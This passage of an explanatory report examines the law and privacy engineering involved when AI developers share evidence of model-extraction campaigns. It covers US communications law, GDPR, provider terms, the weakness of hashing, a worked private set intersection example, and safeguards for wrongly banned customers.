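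The emergency exception doesn't cover the copying of a model's coding ability, because it allows disclosure only to the government and when the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

The 2015 Act overrides these limits on sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, as CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) confirms. The older law matters most for evidence that the 2015 Act may not cover, such as records of accounts that only bought ordinary answers under false names. If the 2015 Act expires on December 11, the older law will matter for all new sharing.

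### Whether the 1986 law covers AI models

The Stored Communications Act covers services that let users send or receive electronic communications, and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that chatbots clearly qualify. For more than 20 years, courts have treated a visit to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have treated search terms as the contents of a communication. By the same reasoning, prompts and answers are contents too. A Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to get a user's data from OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form.

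Other lawyers mostly agree. Panelists quoted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots probably fell into both categories. But Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision on whether the Act protects a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

One court has read the Act much more narrowly. In a 2024 murder case, the defendant wanted the contents of the victim's Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram accounts. The California Court of Appeal held that the Act didn't cover Snap and Meta because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, a former director of law enforcement and security at Google, strongly criticized the ruling in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024). The digital-rights group EFF asked the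 California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, and that court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

Under the California reading, a consumer chatbot might fall outside the Act. Anthropic, for example, may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. An interface sold to businesses under a contract that forbids such uses would more likely be covered. Even then, providers examine prompts for signs of abuse, and a court might count that as a business purpose of their own. The California reading would have a perverse result, because the providers that most restrict their own use of customers' data would have the least freedom to warn others.

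*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress define "processing services" to fit modern technology. Until Congress or a higher court acts, a cautious lawyer will assume that the Act applies. If it does, the fixed instruction that A found in 600 accounts counts as "contents" because a customer wrote it, even after A has removed everything else. A could send B a description of the instruction instead, or rely on the consent the customer gave by accepting A's terms.

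### Removing other people's details

Before a company shares an indicator, the 2015 Act requires it to remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. In CISA's example of a fraudulent email, the sender's address is related to the threat and can stay, but the recipients' names should usually be removed.

The table applies the same test to evidence of extraction. The last column is an interpretation.

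| Evidence held by A | Should A remove it before sharing? |
| --- | --- |
| Email address an operator used to open an account | No, it identifies the threat |
| Name of the person whose API key an operator stole | Usually, unless others can't detect the misuse without it |
| Conversations between real people and DeepSeek's chatbot, which DeepSeek then fed to Claude | Yes, those people aren't part of the campaign |
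| Complete request logs for 600 accounts | A should extract the indicators, because bulk logs may fall outside the Act |

CISA also advises particular care with text that users wrote, which includes almost everything people type into a chatbot and may contain medical or financial details.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) complained that an earlier version of the guidance let companies share personal information about customers as long as they didn't "know" it was unrelated to the threat. A company that checks carelessly is less likely to know this. CDT also objected that the guidance listed privacy laws but left out the communications laws that protect message contents. The 2024 version lists laws on health, credit, education, finance and children's data but still omits the communications laws, although CISA notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

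### Customers in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including email addresses and, in most cases, network addresses. It has no separate category for transfers to rivals or government, so A needs a legal basis for every transfer of a customer's details.

The most likely legal basis for sharing customer data under the GDPR is "legitimate interest". The developer sharing the data must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the customer's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* relies on this basis for detecting fraud, abuse and breaches of Anthropic's terms. It also includes the interests of third parties, which helps if a warning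 mainly protects someone else.

The hardest part is showing that the disclosure is necessary. If A and B could find the same hostile accounts by comparing encrypted lists, A would struggle to explain why it had to send B the names.

Sending data outside Europe requires a further safeguard. Companies often use standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, but an American security agency is unlikely to sign them. The GDPR has an exception for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise the interest, and protecting American developers' lead probably wouldn't count. The 2015 Act doesn't help, since Congress can't override European law. A provider may therefore be able to give CISA the card number of a customer in Ohio but not of one in Dublin.

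### What providers have told their customers

Companies' own terms also limit what customer data they can share. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes a version of the policy that allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data to third parties to protect against fraud and to enforce contracts. That wording is broad enough for most warnings about extraction. But ConductAtlas records that Anthropic adopted a new version on July 8, 2026, and that version excludes data Anthropic processes for enterprise customers, whose own agreements apply instead.

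Providers differ more in what they promise about government requests. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI gives users' content to American law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. The Grok developer asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", a looser standard. These policies concern government demands, so they don't clearly settle what a provider may share voluntarily when it is the victim.

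A provider that has promised to delete a customer's prompts can't search them later, but if the contract allows, it may still be able to check new requests as they arrive and record only whether A's instruction appeared. Courts can also prevent deletion. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

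Tools for finding extraction prompts could also serve other purposes. Pfefferkorn worries about "reverse" warrants, in which police ask for every account that entered a certain prompt. Similar warrants for everyone near a given place grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until it changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An exchange that kept a searchable collection of prompts from several providers would be an obvious target for such warrants. An exchange would have much less to hand over if it compared records without keeping copies.

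### Why hashing doesn't hide a customer

A hash can protect a long, unusual prompt because nobody can list every possible prompt. It gives much less protection to IPv4 addresses, the older and still very common kind of network address, because there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so B could hash every IPv4 address within seconds and look up each hash that A sent.

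Payment card numbers aren't much better. In a 16-digit number, the first eight digits often identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves seven unknown digits, or 10 million possible cards for each issuer prefix. There are at most 10 billion possible American phone numbers. Email addresses are harder to enumerate, but B could hash the billions of addresses that have leaked in past data breaches.

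Providers could mix a secret key into each hash, which would stop outsiders from making the lookup table. But A and B must use the same key or their hashes won't match, so either of them could still make the table.

The hashes can also remain personal data under EU law. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data may be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That exemption would not cover a recipient that can reverse the hashes in seconds.

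### Private set intersection, step by step

In private set intersection (PSI), two parties compare lists and learn only the entries that appear on both. In one common method, each party has its own secret number, so neither can test guesses without the other's help.

Suppose A has a list of suspects' cards, and B wants to know whether any of them belong to its own customers. The example below uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 47. Raising a number to the fifth power and then cubing the result gives the same remainder as cubing first and then raising to the fifth power, so the order of the two secret exponents doesn't matter.

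1. A and B use the same public hash function to turn each card into a number. Card X becomes 2, card Y becomes 3 and card Z becomes 5. B's customers hold X and Y, and A suspects X and Z.
2. B picks the secret 3 and A picks the secret 5.
3. B raises its numbers to the power 3. It sends A the remainders, which are 8 for X and 27 for Y.
4. A raises those to the power 5 and returns them in the same order, as 9 and 42.
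5. A raises its own numbers to the power 5 and sends B the results in random order. They are 32 for X and 23 for Z.
6. B raises those to the power 3 and gets 9 and 41.
7. The number 9 appears in both sets, so B knows that card X is on A's list. It can't tell which card produced 41.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use values about 77 digits long, for which no known method on ordinary computers could recover the secret. B can't guess names and check them against A's list of suspects, as it could with plain hashes, because checking each guess requires A's secret.

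If only B learns the matches, A doesn't find out which of its suspects are B's customers, and B can search its entire customer base without disclosing it. If A shuffles the list in step 4, B learns only how many cards match. Two companies could start with that version and identify the matching cards only if there were enough to justify it.

Labelled private set intersection (PSI) attaches a note to each entry, which the recipient can read only if the entry matches. A developer could use the note to explain why it suspects a customer. Delegated PSI passes the heavy computation to an outside server. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) combines the two for government data.

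### What it costs and what it still reveals

If B has 10 million cards and each masked card takes 32 bytes, B sends A 320 megabytes and receives the same amount back. Each company performs a little over 10 million operations, which would take one modern processor core roughly ten minutes. The computing cost is trivial for an AI company. The companies would spend much more on engineers and lawyers, because they have to agree on formats, permitted uses and who may run a comparison.

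Some information still leaks. A learns roughly how many paying customers B has, which B may want to hide by adding fake entries. For each match, B learns that its customer also has an account with A and that A suspects that customer.

A dishonest participant can learn more by lying about its list. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, warn that PSI remains vulnerable to such "input substitution" even when the protocol guards against other kinds of cheating. In the example, B could replace its customers with all 10 million possible cards under one issuer's prefix. A would see a list of normal size, and B would learn every suspect whose card had that prefix. The companies could limit how often they run the comparison and have an auditor check that the lists are genuine. PSI reduces how much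 rivals must trust each other, but they still need the kind of agreement that the Forum's members signed.

PSI also finds only exact matches, so new virtual cards and reworded prompts defeat it just as they defeat plain hashes.

### Comparing more than two lists

Arpaci and colleagues used secret sharing to design a version for many participants, which reveals an entry only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. With a threshold of two, each card corresponds to a straight line that starts at zero and whose slope depends on the card and on a key that all the participants share. Each participant sends one point on the line to a neutral aggregator, which doesn't have the key.

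Suppose card X's line has a slope of 7. A sends the line's height at position 1, which is 7, and B sends its height at position 2, which is 14. A line through those two points passes through zero, so the aggregator knows that A and B hold the same card, but not which one. C holds a different card, whose line has a slope of 9, and sends its height at position 3, which is 27. A line through A's and C's points misses zero, so their cards differ. The aggregator then tells A and B which of their own entries matched.

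In tests on real network logs, the method compared the lists of 33 institutions, each with up to 144,045 addresses, in 170 seconds. The best earlier method would have taken days. An aggregator that colluded with one participant could get the key and test guesses, so a slower version guards against collusion.

The logs came from CANARIE, which runs a network for Canadian universities and research bodies. Its security programme flags outside addresses that contact several institutions within a short time, a rule that detects 95 percent of attacks on more than one institution. The 106 participants still send CANARIE their logs unencrypted, so the cryptographic version has been tested but is not yet part of the service.

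That rule would work badly for AI providers because legitimate businesses often buy from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, whereas outsiders rarely have a legitimate reason to contact machines inside several universities. For a match to be suspicious, at least one of the lists would have to contain only suspects.

Google's Password Checkup, launched in 2019, uses cryptography related to private set intersection (PSI) to warn people that a password has leaked without showing Google the password. Apple planned to combine PSI with secret sharing to detect known images of child sexual abuse in users' photos, and would have learned about matches only after an account reached about 30. It dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy advocates objected that governments could demand searches for other material. No AI developer appears to have announced that it uses PSI against model extraction.

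### Customers matched by mistake

Private set intersection (PSI) protects people who don't match, but not those who match for an innocent reason. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. If 1 percent of those bans were mistakes, 14,500 accounts would have been wrongly banned. A customer banned by one provider can usually move to another, but one whose details reach several providers may lose access to all the strongest models in the same week.

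Some honest customers run a much higher risk of being wrongly flagged than others. Safety researchers send unusual prompts in bulk, including attempts to get around safeguards, and may run the same tests on every major model. A reseller's honest clients share its payment details and network addresses with its other clients. If three providers ban a reseller on the same day, software used by a small firm that had no part in distillation may stop working.

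Sharing lists of banned accounts could also lead providers to wrongly flag users from particular countries. Anthropic's total includes accounts banned for breaking its rules on supported regions. A student who reaches Claude through a proxy from an unsupported country has broken those rules but isn't copying the model. If Anthropic's list didn't give reasons, another provider might ban the student for extraction, even if that provider sells its service in the student's country. Chinese researchers working abroad could also attract suspicion if providers treated a Chinese bank card or prompts in Chinese as evidence of extraction.

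Identity checks are less severe than bans, but they also intrude on privacy. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's checks sometimes collect face templates. A customer wrongly suspected because of one piece of personal data may have to supply a far more sensitive one to recover their account.

### Notice, appeal and expiry

American credit reporting offers a useful model for notifying banned customers. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell the applicant which agency supplied it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. An AI provider could tell a banned customer that it suspects extraction and that another company's warning played a part, and explain how to appeal. It needn't disclose the card or prompt that matched, because that would help someone who really was running an extraction campaign. It could also wait a day or two before explaining, so that the other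 providers can finish their searches.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and who checks for stolen keys, shared proxies and research. It also has to be quick, since a business that depends on a model may not survive a two-month review. In the meantime, the provider could allow the customer a small number of requests each day, which might keep a small firm running but would be of little use to an operator who needs millions of answers.

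Corrections have to reach everyone who received the original warning. If one developer reinstates a customer, others may still have its flag on file. The STIX format lets a sender mark an earlier indicator as revoked, but recipients also have to reconsider any ban that relied on it.

Flags should expire as well. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed, and other banks check it before accepting a new merchant. Entries last five years, and a listed merchant can find it very hard to accept cards. Five years would be far too long for a proxy address that belongs to a different household next week. A few days would suit addresses, and a few months might suit a payment card, with renewal only if a provider saw new hostile activity.

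Each provider should also decide for itself whether to ban a customer, using evidence from its own records. This helps avoid joint bans, which can raise antitrust concerns. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that an automated score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. If B automatically banned everyone A's software flagged, A could share responsibility for the bans.

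Having each provider make its own decision protects customers less than it seems to, because a shared proxy can mislead all three providers in the same way. Appeals would protect the proxy's honest customers better, as long as a provider that granted an appeal told the others. The exchange could publish how many bans began with another provider's warning and how many of those its members later reversed.
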